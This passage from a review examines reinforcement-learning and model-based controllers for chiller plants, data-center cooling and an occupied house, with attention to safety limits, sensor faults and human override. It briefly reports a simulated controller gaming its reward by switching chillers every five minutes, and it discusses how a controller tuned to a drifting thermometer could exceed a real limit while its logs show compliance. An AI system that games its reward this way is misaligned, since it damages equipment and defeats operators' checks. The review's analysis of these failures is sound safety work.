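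BCOOLER's ten networks had the same weakness, since they shared one dataset and one design and differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they received the data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, likewise warns that closely correlated networks can give narrow uncertainty estimates around a wrong prediction. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the spread of the networks' predictions as a minimum estimate of uncertainty and checking separately for shared errors, either on data held back from training or with experts in the field. Luo and colleagues had found they needed such a check.

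### Models that ignored their own commands

The early networks were trained on less than a year of the old sequence's repetitive records, and their predictions often did not respond to the proposed settings. Such a network can score well on past data and still be useless for control. If it predicts 500 kW whether the chilled water is at 42 or 48 °F, the program can't use it to choose between the two. The spread in predictions across networks may not reveal the problem either, because ten networks with this fault can make nearly the same prediction. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed.

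They turned this check into a set of "unit tests," named after the automatic checks that programmers run on software. The team first used expert knowledge and the plant's records to work out what a change should do. For example, when the wet-bulb temperature was between 55 and 60 °F, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 700 kW of heat, but less at about 2,800 kW. A test could start from a recorded moment with a low load and two chillers running, change the number to one, hold everything else fixed and compare the predicted change in power with the expected change. Another test moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree up or down from 42 °F.

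The team eventually had a few dozen of these relationships and too many individual tests to read by hand. They averaged the errors within each relationship, put them on a common scale and averaged again to get a single score. That score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

Engineers also used the test results to fix the models. They cut the number of sensor readings from 176 to 50 and gave different predictions their own branches of the network, each with fewer inputs. Some models then made larger errors on ordinary prediction but did better on the tests, and the team accepted the larger errors. The models still could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected power use, which mattered because the pumps use a lot of power. The team solved this by discarding the old sequence's records, which were about ten times as plentiful, and training only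 on data from the days when BCOOLER was in control.

This limits what a company can expect from training on old logs. The networks learned about the pumps from data generated by a learned controller that was already varying the settings of a working plant. Each day added only about 300 examples, and the facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the old sequence within a few weeks. The team had no accurate simulator of the plant, so some learning on the live system was hard to avoid.

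The tests covered only relationships that someone had thought to include, and the expected answers came partly from the same records that had caused the networks' errors. Averaging the errors can also hide a serious fault. If a model has an error of 0.1 on 29 relationships and 1.0 on the thirtieth, its average is 0.13, and it ranks above a model with an error of 0.14 on all thirty. If the thirtieth relationship is the effect of turning off a chiller, the second model may well be safer. A minimum standard for each important relationship would catch this fault.

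### Writing down the limits

Some of what the managers wanted was difficult to express as a reward. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) show this problem in a simulated plant with two chillers in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Several of them also worked on BCOOLER, whose behavior in real facilities they say motivated the study. They wanted one chiller to run at a time, switching every few hours so that both did equal work. A learning program that controlled everything learned to switch the chillers on and off every five minutes, which collected the reward for equal use sooner but would damage real machines. It earned a slightly higher total reward than a program that behaved as the researchers intended.

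Penalizing frequent switching did not help, because the programs then failed to learn anything useful. Wong and colleagues had more success when they divided the work. One learner chose which chillers to run and for how long, up to four hours at a time, and another adjusted the water temperatures. In the simulation, this arrangement used 10 percent less energy than the program that switched every five minutes.

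In the live trials, Luo and colleagues divided the work in a similar way but gave the slower decision to hand-written rules. These rules, based on expert judgment and past data, set how many chillers to run, and the networks helped choose the other settings. The team left the order in which the chillers took turns out of BCOOLER's control because it could change only every few weeks. Keeping to the two-hour minimum between starts therefore did not depend on a network's forecast of the next two hours. This was safer, but it also means that the 9 and 13 percent savings came from both learning and new hand-written rules.

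The other limits had to come from people. Facility managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but nobody had ever asked them to list every unacceptable situation in advance, in a form that a program could check. Before the trials, the team worked with them and with Trane, and drew on its own experience, to produce the 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints.

Some of these were complicated. One had the form

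t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂)))).

Here t₁ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are a mix of measurements and values that the manager could change. Luo and colleagues do not say what each one represents, but the formula matches a common rule in which a target changes with conditions. Suppose the water target falls steadily from 50 to 44 °F as the outdoor temperature rises from 60 to 80 °F. At 70 °F outdoors, the target is 47 °F, and the formula allows the water to be 3 °F warmer, so the limit is 50 °F. On a cool day, the same calculation would give 53 °F, but a fixed cap, h₃, might limit it to 52 °F. An error in any one of these values would change the limit even if the software stayed the same.

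Limits that are each reasonable can also be impossible to satisfy together. For example, one rule might require 1,400 gallons of condenser water a minute for each running chiller, another might cap the total at 2,500 gallons, and a third might require two chillers to run. Two chillers would need 2,800 gallons a minute, so no setting satisfies all three rules. Luo and colleagues discovered real conflicts when BCOOLER produced no command because its filters had removed every candidate. The plant returned to the old sequence, and engineers then worked with Trane to find out which limits conflicted and which the plant needed.

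The team found other mistakes by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old sequence. Several times, the old sequence had used settings that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. Some limits on readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. The team and Trane relaxed some limits in response.

The old sequence's record was a reasonable guide because the plant had already run with those settings. But the record is evidence for them only in the conditions where the old sequence used them. A learned controller may choose the same setting far more often, or combine it with settings that the old sequence never used with it.

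This process was also much better at finding limits that were too strict than limits that were too loose. An overly strict limit blocks a command or wastes energy, which gives engineers who are trying to save energy a reason to investigate. A missing limit gives them no such reason, because the controller can operate in ways the limit would have prevented, and the savings may even improve. The remaining protections are then the plant's own safety checks and a person who notices the controller's behavior and objects. Luo and colleagues do not report an accident from a missing limit, but they also do not describe a systematic search for missing limits.

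### Faulty readings

The team checked the plant's data before the trials and found readings that were missing, physically impossible or stuck at one value, and others that jumped suddenly. Some sensors also reported in different units from those used in the limits. This mismatch can disable a limit even when the software filters candidates correctly. If the program compares a limit of 45 °F with a sensor that reports in Celsius, water at 59 °F passes because the sensor reads 15.

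Engineers could recalculate some of the faulty values and left others out of the training data. They also made a checklist from the problems at their first site, which sped up the work at the next one. Similar faults appeared after BCOOLER took control. Automatic checks caught many of them, and when a reading was missing for a short time, the program filled the gap with a recent value. The team noticed others only by watching BCOOLER's performance closely, or after the plant had removed it from control.

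Faulty sensor readings are a general problem for building control. They can lead a controller to break temperature requirements and waste energy, according to *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (O'Neill and Zhu, 2021). The paper's system generates several estimates of the true temperature, predicts which is most accurate and passes that one to the learned controller. In experiments, this greatly reduced temperature violations under several kinds of sensor fault, but it adds another learned component that can be wrong.

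The plants also changed over time. Dirt and mineral deposits slowly made the chillers less efficient, and cleaning restored them at once. Temperature sensors drifted, then jumped when technicians recalibrated them. During the trials, engineers several times changed the software that passed BCOOLER's commands to the equipment. Daily retraining helped the networks adapt, but each retraining used all the data collected so far, so the newest day was always a small part of it.

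BCOOLER once adapted well to a miscalibrated sensor. Each chiller had its own thermometer for the water leaving it and adjusted its cooling to hold that reading at a setpoint. A master thermometer measured the supply water, and its reading had an upper limit of 45 °F. In this case, the chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the master. A setpoint of 45 °F would have brought the master reading down to 43 °F, and the chiller would have worked harder than the limit required. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F instead, which brought the master reading to 45 °F.

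Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement that BCOOLER discovered, which is right if the master thermometer was accurate. The networks had learned the difference between the two thermometers from data, without anyone writing a correction. But the disagreement alone does not establish which thermometer was wrong. If the chiller's thermometer was accurate and the master read 2 °F too low, the supply water was at 47 °F, and BCOOLER had broken the intended limit even though every record showed that it had stayed within it.

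The 45 °F limit applied to the master thermometer's reading, and a controller designed to save energy will raise the water temperature until that reading reaches the limit. If the master thermometer drifted to read 3 °F too low, BCOOLER could learn to supply water at 48 °F. A fixed rule that held the chiller's own thermometer at 45 °F would be unaffected by this drift, though it would waste energy whenever the chiller's thermometer read too high. BCOOLER used energy more efficiently but depended more on the master thermometer.

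Recalibrating the chiller's thermometer could also cause trouble. A setpoint of 47 °F would then produce a master reading of 47 °F, 2 °F over the limit, and BCOOLER might choose the wrong setpoint until its networks learned the new relationship.

Two simple measures would reduce these risks. The team plotted the chiller's thermometer readings against the master's for periods when only one chiller was running and the two should nearly match. Software could make the same comparison continuously and alert staff if the difference grew. Operators could also cap the chiller's setpoint directly. At one site, BCOOLER could choose any chiller setpoint from 40 to 52 °F, which would have permitted 47. A cap of 46 °F would have reduced the savings but provided a limit that did not depend on the master thermometer.

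### Who could switch BCOOLER on and off

BCOOLER gained control only when an operator flipped a switch, so Google and DeepMind could not put their own software in charge. Removing it was much easier. Control returned automatically to the old sequence after a serious violation or a missing command. Google's team and Trane could also each disable BCOOLER by hand whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, without having to show that it had broken a rule. Only Trane could then restore it. Luo and colleagues are less clear about what happened after an automatic removal, which matters because a controller that returned by itself could break the same limit repeatedly.

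These rules resemble the failover and human override among the eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao listed for Google's data centers, but Luo and colleagues also explain who had authority over the software. Either side could stop it on its own judgment, but only the company that ran the building controls could decide to start it. If the two sides disagreed, the plant therefore ran under its old controller. This arrangement suits a cooling plant because the old controller is safe and only uses some extra energy. It would offer less protection in a system without an acceptable conventional controller.

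The automatic removal responded to a violation only after it had happened. It also relied on the same sensors as BCOOLER, so it would not have acted in the example of the master thermometer that reads too low. Manual removal could cover such cases, but only if somebody noticed the odd behavior. Engineers regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the old sequence's during the trials, but they would be less likely to do so after several uneventful years.

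The alternating days had a safety benefit that the team does not mention. The old sequence ran the plant every other day, so staff could see that it still worked, and the plant switched between the two controllers dozens of times. In a permanent installation, the old sequence might go unused for months while equipment and settings changed. Operators could keep some of the benefit by scheduling regular days under the old sequence, which would also provide a fresh baseline for measuring savings.

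Luo and colleagues do not report the number of removals, so it is unclear how often BCOOLER needed to be stopped. They also do not explain how they counted the rest of the day after a removal. If they attributed those hours to the old sequence or left them out, BCOOLER's results would come mainly from hours when it was working properly. This would have little effect on the comparison if removals were rare.

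### After the trials

BCOOLER needed extensive engineering for each site, and Luo and colleagues write that large-scale use would depend on reducing it. By July 2022, Google had begun offering a similar service to its cloud customers, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (2022). Trane later bought BrainBox AI, whose software adjusts heating and cooling equipment automatically. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025) reports that this software cut energy use by nearly 15 percent at three grocery warehouses, more than double the target.

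In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a newer controller that combines model predictive control with a neural network for forecasting how a building will heat up and cool down. The company reported savings of up to 19 percent in early testing, called the work exploratory and said field trials were the next step.

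## Live experiments in server halls

The plants that Google and Trane controlled could tolerate slightly overheated water for a while. Operators of server halls allow less deviation, because warm air reaches the machines within minutes. Two research teams have still put working halls under learned controllers. To keep the servers from overheating while the programs learned, a team at Google let its program try random commands within set limits for three hours, and a team in China trained its program entirely on old records. Both programs controlled the air handlers that cool the server rooms, not the chiller plant.

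### Three hours of random commands

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic and colleagues describe a Google server floor with many dozens of air handlers, each with a fan and a valve that admits chilled water. Each unit had its own hand-tuned feedback loop, which kept the air leaving the unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. Because the loops worked independently, some units could end up doing little while others ran at full capacity, and another layer of software had to rebalance them. The team wanted one program to set all the fans and valves together and to control cold-aisle temperature directly.

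The program started with a model that predicted no change, whatever the fans and valves did. To learn a better model, it moved every fan and valve at random every 30 seconds, within two limits. Each setting had to stay in a range the team chose from historical data and could change by only a certain amount per step. If a fan's range is 50 to 80 percent and its largest step is 5 points, it could move from 60 percent to anywhere between 55 and 65, but from 79 it could go no higher than 80. The step limit also protects the equipment, because large changes can wear it out over time.

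Both constrain the controller's actions and do not directly limit the temperature. A reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration, but the answer isn't in the paper. Ranges taken from history can also allow combinations that have never occurred. If each fan had run at 50 percent at some time, the limits would allow all of them to do so together, even if they never had. That would have been very unlikely here, because dozens of fans moving at random seldom all slow down at once.

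The model that the program fitted has the form

x_t = A₁x_{t−1} + … + A₅x_{t−5} + B₁u_{t−1} + … + B₅u_{t−5} + C d_{t−1}.

Here x is the temperature and air-pressure readings, u is the fan and valve commands, and d is the servers' power and the temperature of the incoming water, which the program cannot control. A, B and C are tables of numbers fitted to the data. The model uses data from the last five steps, or two and a half minutes. It is linear, so if it predicts that speeding up a fan by 10 points cools an aisle by 0.1 °C, it also predicts that 20 points cools it by 0.2 °C. Real cooling is not linear, but a linear approximation can be close enough over a narrow range.

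Three hours contain only 360 steps, far too few to learn how every air handler affects every sensor. The team therefore used the floor plan to limit what the model had to learn. In the model, a cold aisle's temperature depends only on readings from the nearest three aisles and on the nearest six air handlers. The model also uses the same parameters wherever the layout is the same, so a hall with 60 air handlers might provide dozens of examples at each step. The program used the median reading from each group of neighboring sensors, so that one broken sensor would have little effect.

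The finished controller uses model predictive control. Every 30 seconds, it looks for the plan with the lowest total of

Σ q(x − x*)² + Σ r(u − u_min)²

over the next several steps. The first sum measures how far the readings are from their targets, x*. The second measures how hard the fans and valves work above their minimum, and q and r set the importance of each. The limits on range and step size still apply.

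Temperature appears only in the first sum, as a penalty rather than a hard limit. The penalty is the same whether an aisle is 1 °C too cold or 1 °C too warm, although only the excess heat threatens the servers. Operators can compensate by setting the target well below the temperature that would cause harm. Lazic and colleagues plot temperatures relative to the target, so readers cannot tell from the charts how large the gap was between the target and a harmful temperature.

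### A week of logs against three hours of exploration

The team also tested whether the exploration was necessary. It trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and let each resulting controller run the floor for about a day.

| Training data | Data near both targets | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random commands | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| One week of the old controllers' logs | 77.2% | 117.9 |
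| Three hours of commands that looked best at the time | 87.9% | 140.4 |

"Near" means that the temperature is within 0.25 °C of its target and the air pressure is similarly close to its own. The cost, in arbitrary units, is a weighted measure of fan power and water use during those periods.

The controller trained on logs performed worse than the one trained on exploration data, even though the logs held 56 times as much data. The old control loops are the likely reason. If they always kept the air 3 °C warmer than the water, a model could predict the air temperature by adding 3 to the water temperature, without learning that the valve has any effect. Luo and colleagues' early networks made predictions that ignored the commands for much the same reason. Still, the controller trained on logs cost only 7 percent more and was near its targets for over three-quarters of the data. Replanning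 every 30 seconds probably helped.

Surprisingly, the third controller cost 27 percent more than the first, though it held its targets best. While gathering its data, it had always done what its current model recommended, so it rarely tried anything that could prove the model wrong. The incoming water was warmer during its test, but that does not seem to explain the gap. When Lazic and colleagues grouped periods with similar water temperatures and server loads, this controller still cost at least 18 percent more in every group.

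The team then compared one day of the new controller with a week of the old loops, giving both the same target temperature for the air leaving each unit. The old loops kept the temperature closer to the target. The new controller cost 12 percent more than the old loops when the servers were less busy and the water was colder, but 31 percent less when the servers were busier and the water was warmer.

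Overall, the new controller scored 17.9 percent lower on its own cost formula, which squares fan speeds and valve openings. Jadhav and Liu cite this figure as a cost reduction at Google's data centers, but the saving in dollars was 6 percent, or about 9 percent when the controller regulated the cold aisles directly. Lazic and colleagues attribute the 9 percent partly to running at slightly higher values, and they write that a precise figure would need longer tests.

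Temperatures stayed close to their targets most of the time, and when the team changed the cold-aisle target, the temperature quickly reached the new value with little overshoot. These results are encouraging, but the tests lasted only days, with water entering at roughly 20 to 21 °C and the servers at about 65 to 85 percent of their maximum load. The paper gives no peak temperature or count of violations and describes no fallback controller. It also leaves open how a controller in long-term use would handle rare conditions, for which the team thought more exploration might be necessary.

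The practical attraction of live experiments is speed. Setting up the controls for a new server floor usually takes weeks, and a new floor has no logs to learn from.

### Training on old records alone

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a controller trained on existing logs, without exploration. They tested it in two rooms of a large commercial data center in China that house servers for a video-sharing website. The servers in the first room draw about 550 kW and are cooled by 11 air-cooling units, while those in the second draw about 610 kW and are cooled by 10. The logs covered 20 months for the first room and 15 for the second at five-minute intervals, but they included only the narrow range of fan speeds and valve openings that the old feedback loops had used.

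To get more from these records, Zhan and colleagues built physical structure into their model in two ways. The first is a map of the room. The model is a graph neural network, which treats each sensor and cooling unit as a point and links those that affect each other, so a prediction for one sensor depends mainly on its neighbors and the units that blow air toward it. Lazic and colleagues used the floor plan for the same purpose. When Zhan and colleagues removed the map, the predictions became much worse, especially several steps ahead.

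The second is a consistency check. A forward model predicts how the room will change over the next step, and a backward model starts from the result and predicts the change in reverse. Suppose the forward model predicts that an aisle at 24.0 °C will warm by 0.3 °C. Given 24.3 °C and the same commands, the backward model should return −0.3 °C. If it returns −0.1 °C, training penalizes the difference. The real check uses the network's internal variables rather than temperatures. Zhan and colleagues call this time-reversal symmetry, but it requires only that the two models agree, not that heat flow backward.

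The check needs no recorded outcome, so the program can apply it to commands that the old controller never gave. It serves a similar purpose to the spread among BCOOLER's ten networks and can also miss shared errors.

### Keeping the policy near the data

An RL program trained on logs has to estimate the long-run reward of actions that nobody tried. Some of those estimates will be much too high by chance, and a program that looks for the highest reward will tend to find them. Zhan and colleagues counter this by choosing the policy, π, that maximizes

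λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − D.

Here s is a set of readings from the log, a is the command the old controller gave at that moment, and π(s) is the command the new policy would give. Q is the estimated long-run reward, λ sets its weight, and D is the disagreement between the forward and backward models. If the old controller ran a fan at 60 percent, a policy that chooses 55 percent incurs a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025. At 30 percent, the penalty is 0.09, which is 36 times as large. The policy can still choose 30 percent, but only if the estimated reward is large enough.

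The reward falls with the cube of fan speed and with wider valve openings. It also falls as the cold aisles approach their limit of 25 °C, through a penalty of ln(1 + e^(T − 25)) for each sensor, where T is the sensor's temperature in °C. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 3.05 at 28 °C. Above the limit it grows by about one unit per degree, but the formula does not forbid exceeding the limit.

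The installed policy reads the sensors every five minutes and writes fan speeds and valve openings directly to the cooling units. The software first removes faulty sensor data, then averages the policy's latest output with the previous four. This prevents sudden jumps, but a new command takes 20 minutes to have its full effect, which could be slow in an emergency. Zhan and colleagues describe no check for unusual commands at this stage and no automatic return to the old loops. They acknowledge that the penalty may not ensure safety in some special conditions and suggest stricter methods as future work.

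### The Chinese test record

The data center's operator added its own safeguard by letting the team control only four units in each room at first, then six, and finally all of them. Between January and December 2024, the controller ran for more than 2,000 hours, and the team reports that the cold aisles never exceeded 25 °C.

The longest comparison was in the second room, where the learned controller ran four units from June 17 to July 1 and the old loops ran them for the next two weeks. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server load, and both controllers kept the aisles below 25 °C. This is good evidence that the learned controller can run for two weeks without trouble, but weaker evidence about what it would do alone, because the old loops were still running the room's other six units and could have made up for a mistake.

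The 2,000 hours are also limited evidence that violations are rare. If violations occurred at random at a steady rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as one every 670 hours, or about one a month. The controller also ran only some of the units for part of that time.

The savings of 14 to 21 percent are reductions in the ratio of cooling-unit energy to server energy. The highest figures, 21 percent in one room and 20 percent in the other, come from runs of 24 and 55 hours in the fall with every unit under learned control. The baseline was a few hours under the old control loops in May. Half a year is a long gap for such a comparison, but the team also plotted the energy ratio for the day before and the day after each switch to learned control. Server load and water temperature were steady over that period, and the ratio dropped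 clearly at the switch.

The 21 percent saving was about 5 kW in a room whose servers drew 578 kW, and it excludes the chillers and pumps. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could shift some of the cooling work to the chiller plant. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water. They do not report chiller power, but any increase in it was probably small because the servers produced about the same heat under both controllers.

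Because the operator would not let them try riskier methods in production, the researchers also built a small test room with 22 servers, one air conditioner and a stricter cold-aisle limit of 22 °C. They ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Two other RL methods, trained on logs from the same room, saved energy but let the cold aisle exceed the limit. Zhan and colleagues' method kept it below the limit throughout and was the most efficient. It also beat Lazic and colleagues' method, but that method's main advantage is coordinating many air conditioners, and the test room had only one.

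Several of the researchers work for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the research, and the Tsinghua University group that developed the controller is building a startup. The evidence would be stronger if an independent team repeated the tests at another site. Zhan and colleagues list testing in only one commercial data center as a limitation.

### What each kind of data leaves out

Three hours of random commands cover many combinations of settings but only a few hours of weather and server load, so a model trained on them may fail on an unusually hot day. Twenty months of logs cover two summers or winters and many busy and quiet days, but few settings, so a model trained on the logs may fail when the controller uses new settings.

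The two approaches also put the servers at risk at different times. Exploration does so during training, in a short period that staff can plan for and supervise. Training on logs poses no risk to the servers until the policy takes live control. The first day of live control is then an experiment, because the policy is useful only if it acts differently from the old controller. The two RL methods that overheated the test room had also learned from logs, which shows that a policy trained without risk to the servers can still be unsafe to run.

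The difference between the approaches shrinks in long-term use. Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new records every few months and retraining on them. Those records would include the learned policy's own commands, so each new policy could move a little further from the original controller, and the system would in effect explore very slowly. That seems a reasonable way to learn, as long as someone also compares each policy with the original controller, because small changes from one policy to the next can add up to a large one.

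A few hours of exploration within familiar ranges looks like a modest risk in a hall with working conventional controls and staff watching, and Lazic and colleagues' comparison suggests that a model can learn a good deal from it. The case for learning from existing logs instead is stronger where a small mistake could overheat the servers before anyone can react. Physical knowledge helps with both approaches because it lets a model learn from less data and gives it some basis for predicting the effects of settings missing from the records.

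### From simulator to partial control

Engineers can also test a controller in stages before it runs a whole hall. *LC-Opt* (2025) is a set of simulated control tasks for liquid-cooled data centers, built on a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system. It sets out an unusually explicit plan with four stages: training and safety checks in the simulator, tests on a small physical cooling loop, silent running in a real data center without controlling the equipment, and supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. Only the simulator work is complete.

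In the simulator, a learned controller that ran only the cooling towers cut their power use by 12 percent, but the servers spent only 45 percent of the time in their intended temperature range, down from 77 percent under the conventional rules. Learned control of both the towers and the coolant raised the share to 84 percent, with a smaller power saving of 5 percent. It is much better to discover this flaw in software than on Frontier. But a simulator can only reveal problems that its equations include, and they may not include a stuck valve or a mislabeled sensor.

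In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new controller receives live readings and computes commands, but the software only records those commands while the old controller runs the plant. This is a good test of the connections, the sensor data and whether the commands look sensible. The LC-Opt plan describes it as a way to verify performance without any risk. It does avoid the risk, but the plan overstates how well it can verify performance. If the old controller runs a fan at 70 percent and the new one would have chosen 55, the next temperature reading shows the effect of 70. Even a month of such readings would not show whether 55 percent was enough, and training on logs has the same limitation.

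Partial control is therefore the first stage that tests the new commands on the real hall. Zhan and colleagues followed a version of this process without a simulator, checking candidate policies against recorded data and inspecting their outputs before letting the best ones control four units. The units still under the old control make this stage safer, but they can also hide errors, so the move to controlling all the units needs close supervision too.

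### Other live systems in 2025 and 2026

The Japanese technology company NTT DATA says in *AI in action saving energy cutting costs and keeping data centers cool* that it has gone from a digital twin to live control at its Rhine-Ruhr 1 data center in Bonn. Data Centre Magazine (2026) also described the system as deployed in April 2026. The software, from the German company etalytics, combines operating records with physical equations, so it can estimate how a pump will behave at 80 percent of capacity even if the records only show it at 100 percent. Engineers can simulate a full year in five-minute steps before the software controls anything.

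The Bonn safeguards are more specific than those in either research paper. The plant ignores the software's suggestions if someone has set it to manual mode, if communication fails or if values go outside the defined setpoint ranges. Staff in the control center watch the process and can return to the conventional controls at any time. The software runs on a server inside the building, so it does not depend on an outside connection. NTT DATA reports that the chillers used 19.1 percent less energy in the first few months, at the outdoor temperatures that occurred in that period. It expects savings of up to 25 percent over a full year. It does not explain how it calculated the baseline or how often the safeguards acted.

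The Japanese telecom company KDDI has used AI to control the air conditioning in its server rooms since fiscal 2024, and cooling them takes about 35 percent less power, according to *KDDI*, an article from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA. The system maps the temperature around the racks and runs only as many air conditioners as it needs. This saves power but could leave less cooling immediately available if a running unit fails, so it matters how quickly an idle unit can start. The article gives no baseline, temperature record or description of a fallback.

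Another Japanese project began as a trial in July 2026. Cooling Post's *Using AI to predict the thermal state of servers* reports that NTT Data and the air-conditioner maker Daikin planned to predict temperatures inside servers and use the predictions to control air conditioning, chillers and liquid cooling together. They intended to test the system at an NTT Data site during fiscal 2026, which in Japan runs until March 2027, and to sell it the following year. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* calls it a joint proof of concept. Neither report includes results.

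The project's main idea is to estimate the temperature inside servers from power use and other indirect readings, because a data center often cannot get internal sensor data when its customers own the machines. These estimates could give earlier warning than an aisle thermometer. But the controller would be trying to limit a predicted temperature, so the companies will need real internal readings from some servers to check the predictions.

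### Methods not yet tested in production

Many other papers report safe control only in simulation or in trials outside production. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026), for example, describes a controller that reads the queue of computing jobs and sends coolant to a rack 20 to 60 seconds before the heat arrives. In 120 paired trials, it reduced temperature violations by 56 percent but used 25 percent more pumping effort. Early cooling makes sense for dense racks, but a live test would have to include late jobs, wrong job labels and pumps that respond slowly. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers have often validated learned cooling policies on air-cooled facilities rather than on supercomputers cooled with warm water. Researchers have yet to show that methods tested only in simulation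 can stay within their limits when sensors fail and equipment ages, or can return a hot hall to the old controls without making it hotter.

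## Field tests in occupied homes and offices

Data centers have staff who watch the temperature, but in a home or an office the first sign of a bad decision is often a complaint from someone who feels cold. Researchers have little experience with RL in such places. Khabbazi and colleagues counted 16 papers that tested RL for heating and cooling in the field, against 638 that did not. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) report that the peer-reviewed tests in homes added up to 43 days. They ran RL and MPC for about a month each in the same occupied house and published an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

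### One house, two controllers

The house is a detached 1920s home in West Lafayette, Indiana. A heat pump warms it by drawing heat from the outdoor air, and electric resistance heaters provide backup. Each hour, the controller in charge planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a new setpoint. The occupants had asked for 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C the rest of the day.

Both controllers used the same simple model of the house:

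C · dT/dt = (T_m − T)/R_m + (T_out − T)/R_out + Q.

Here T is the indoor air temperature, T_m is the temperature of the walls and furniture, and T_out is the outdoor temperature. R_m and R_out measure how strongly the house resists heat flow. Q is the heat from the equipment, the sun and the people inside, and C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree.

Engineers fitted the MPC's model to past records and did not update it afterward, while the RL program, Ibex-RL, kept learning. Before installation, Ibex-RL fitted its model and a set of cost weights to a month of records so that its plans imitated the old controls. After installation, it adjusted both every two hours on the first day and every midnight after that.

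Mulayim and colleagues had planned to use Gnu-RL, an older program that Chen, Cai and Bergés published in 2019. It had already run in a commercial building but proved unworkable in the house. They cited "practical limitations" without listing them, but their changes suggest two likely weaknesses. Gnu-RL fits a general linear equation whose numbers have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer cannot easily tell whether a fitted model is sensible. It also needs someone to set the cost weights by hand. Ibex-RL uses the physical equation above and learns the weights. The rework took a PhD student about 45 days.

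After adjustment for weather, RL used 20.9 percent less heating energy than the ordinary constant setpoint, and MPC used 18.1 percent less. On a day averaging 0 °C, the constant setpoint would use about 51 kWh, MPC 42 and RL 41. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the savings are 3 to 38 percent for RL and 4 to 31 percent for MPC, so the test cannot show which saved more.

Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C under the constant setpoint, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under RL, while the occupants' schedule averaged 19.5 °C. When Mulayim and colleagues compared energy use at equal differences between indoor and outdoor temperature, to remove the effect of a cooler house, the savings fell to 8.0 percent for RL and 11.3 percent for MPC. The difference between the two could be due to chance.

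The baseline was also fairly easy to beat because it held about the same temperature day and night. A programmable thermostat that followed the occupants' schedule could have achieved some of the saving. MPC alternated with the baseline in early 2023, but RL ran in January and February 2025, so any change in the house or its occupants' habits over those two years would affect RL's result.

### The first cold days

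Occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the month of RL control. The first complaint came on the second day, after the indoor temperature had dropped, even though the reward gave comfort substantial weight. The reward deducted $3 for each hour that the house was one degree off target, the same amount as for using 20 kWh of electricity.

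But the reward did not choose the heating directly. Ibex-RL made its plans with a simpler formula that adds up, for each hour,

½ · O · (T − T_target)² + ½ · R · P²,

where P is heating power and O and R are the weights on comfort and energy. (The heat pump and the backup heaters each had their own R.) The reward only adjusted these weights from one update to the next. After the imitation stage, O was close to zero. If O is 0.01, a house that is 2 °C too cold adds 0.02 to the cost, and at that price almost any amount of heating looks like a waste. If O is 1, the same cold adds 2. The updates raised O to about 1 on the first day and more slowly after that.

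O probably started so low because the records came mostly from periods with a constant setpoint, when the house was rarely far from its target temperature. They therefore contained little evidence of how strongly the old thermostat reacted to a cold room. A program can match the old controller's power use on ordinary days without reproducing that reaction.

The steady records also made it harder to fit the model. In Ibex-RL's initial model, heat escaped outdoors about twice as easily as in the MPC's, but the walls and furniture were at 26 °C instead of 21 °C. These differences cancel in mild weather. Ignoring heat from the sun, people and appliances, the house would need about 4.4 kW under either model to stay at 19 °C when it is 7 °C outside. At −10 °C, it would need 13 kW under the MPC's model and 20 kW under Ibex-RL's. These figures are calculated, not measured, but comparing the models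 this way before installation would have shown that Ibex-RL's needed checking in cold weather. Ibex-RL had learned from November records and took over in late January.

Mulayim and colleagues suggest setting the initial weights by simulating plans on past weather and adjusting the weights until the plans score well on the reward. That would probably have exposed the near-zero comfort weight. But they note that imitation had also taught the program to avoid the backup heaters, so without it engineers would have to add that preference by hand.

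The software rejected any setpoint below 17 °C under both RL and MPC. Mulayim and colleagues write that this kept the house from ever reaching unsafe temperatures. That claim is a little too strong, because the limit applied only to the setpoint, and the house could still have become dangerously cold if the heat pump had failed.

The other two complaints came in the middle of the month, and the limit could not have prevented them either. Both times, the setpoint and the indoor temperature were 18 °C, as scheduled for that hour. Perhaps the occupants were still awake, or cold walls made the rooms feel colder than the air. The controller's records showed no problem, and only the survey showed that the schedule did not fully describe what the occupants wanted. There is no matching count of complaints for the MPC period, and Mulayim and colleagues do not report whether anyone turned up the thermostat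 by hand.

### Planning in kilowatts, commanding in degrees

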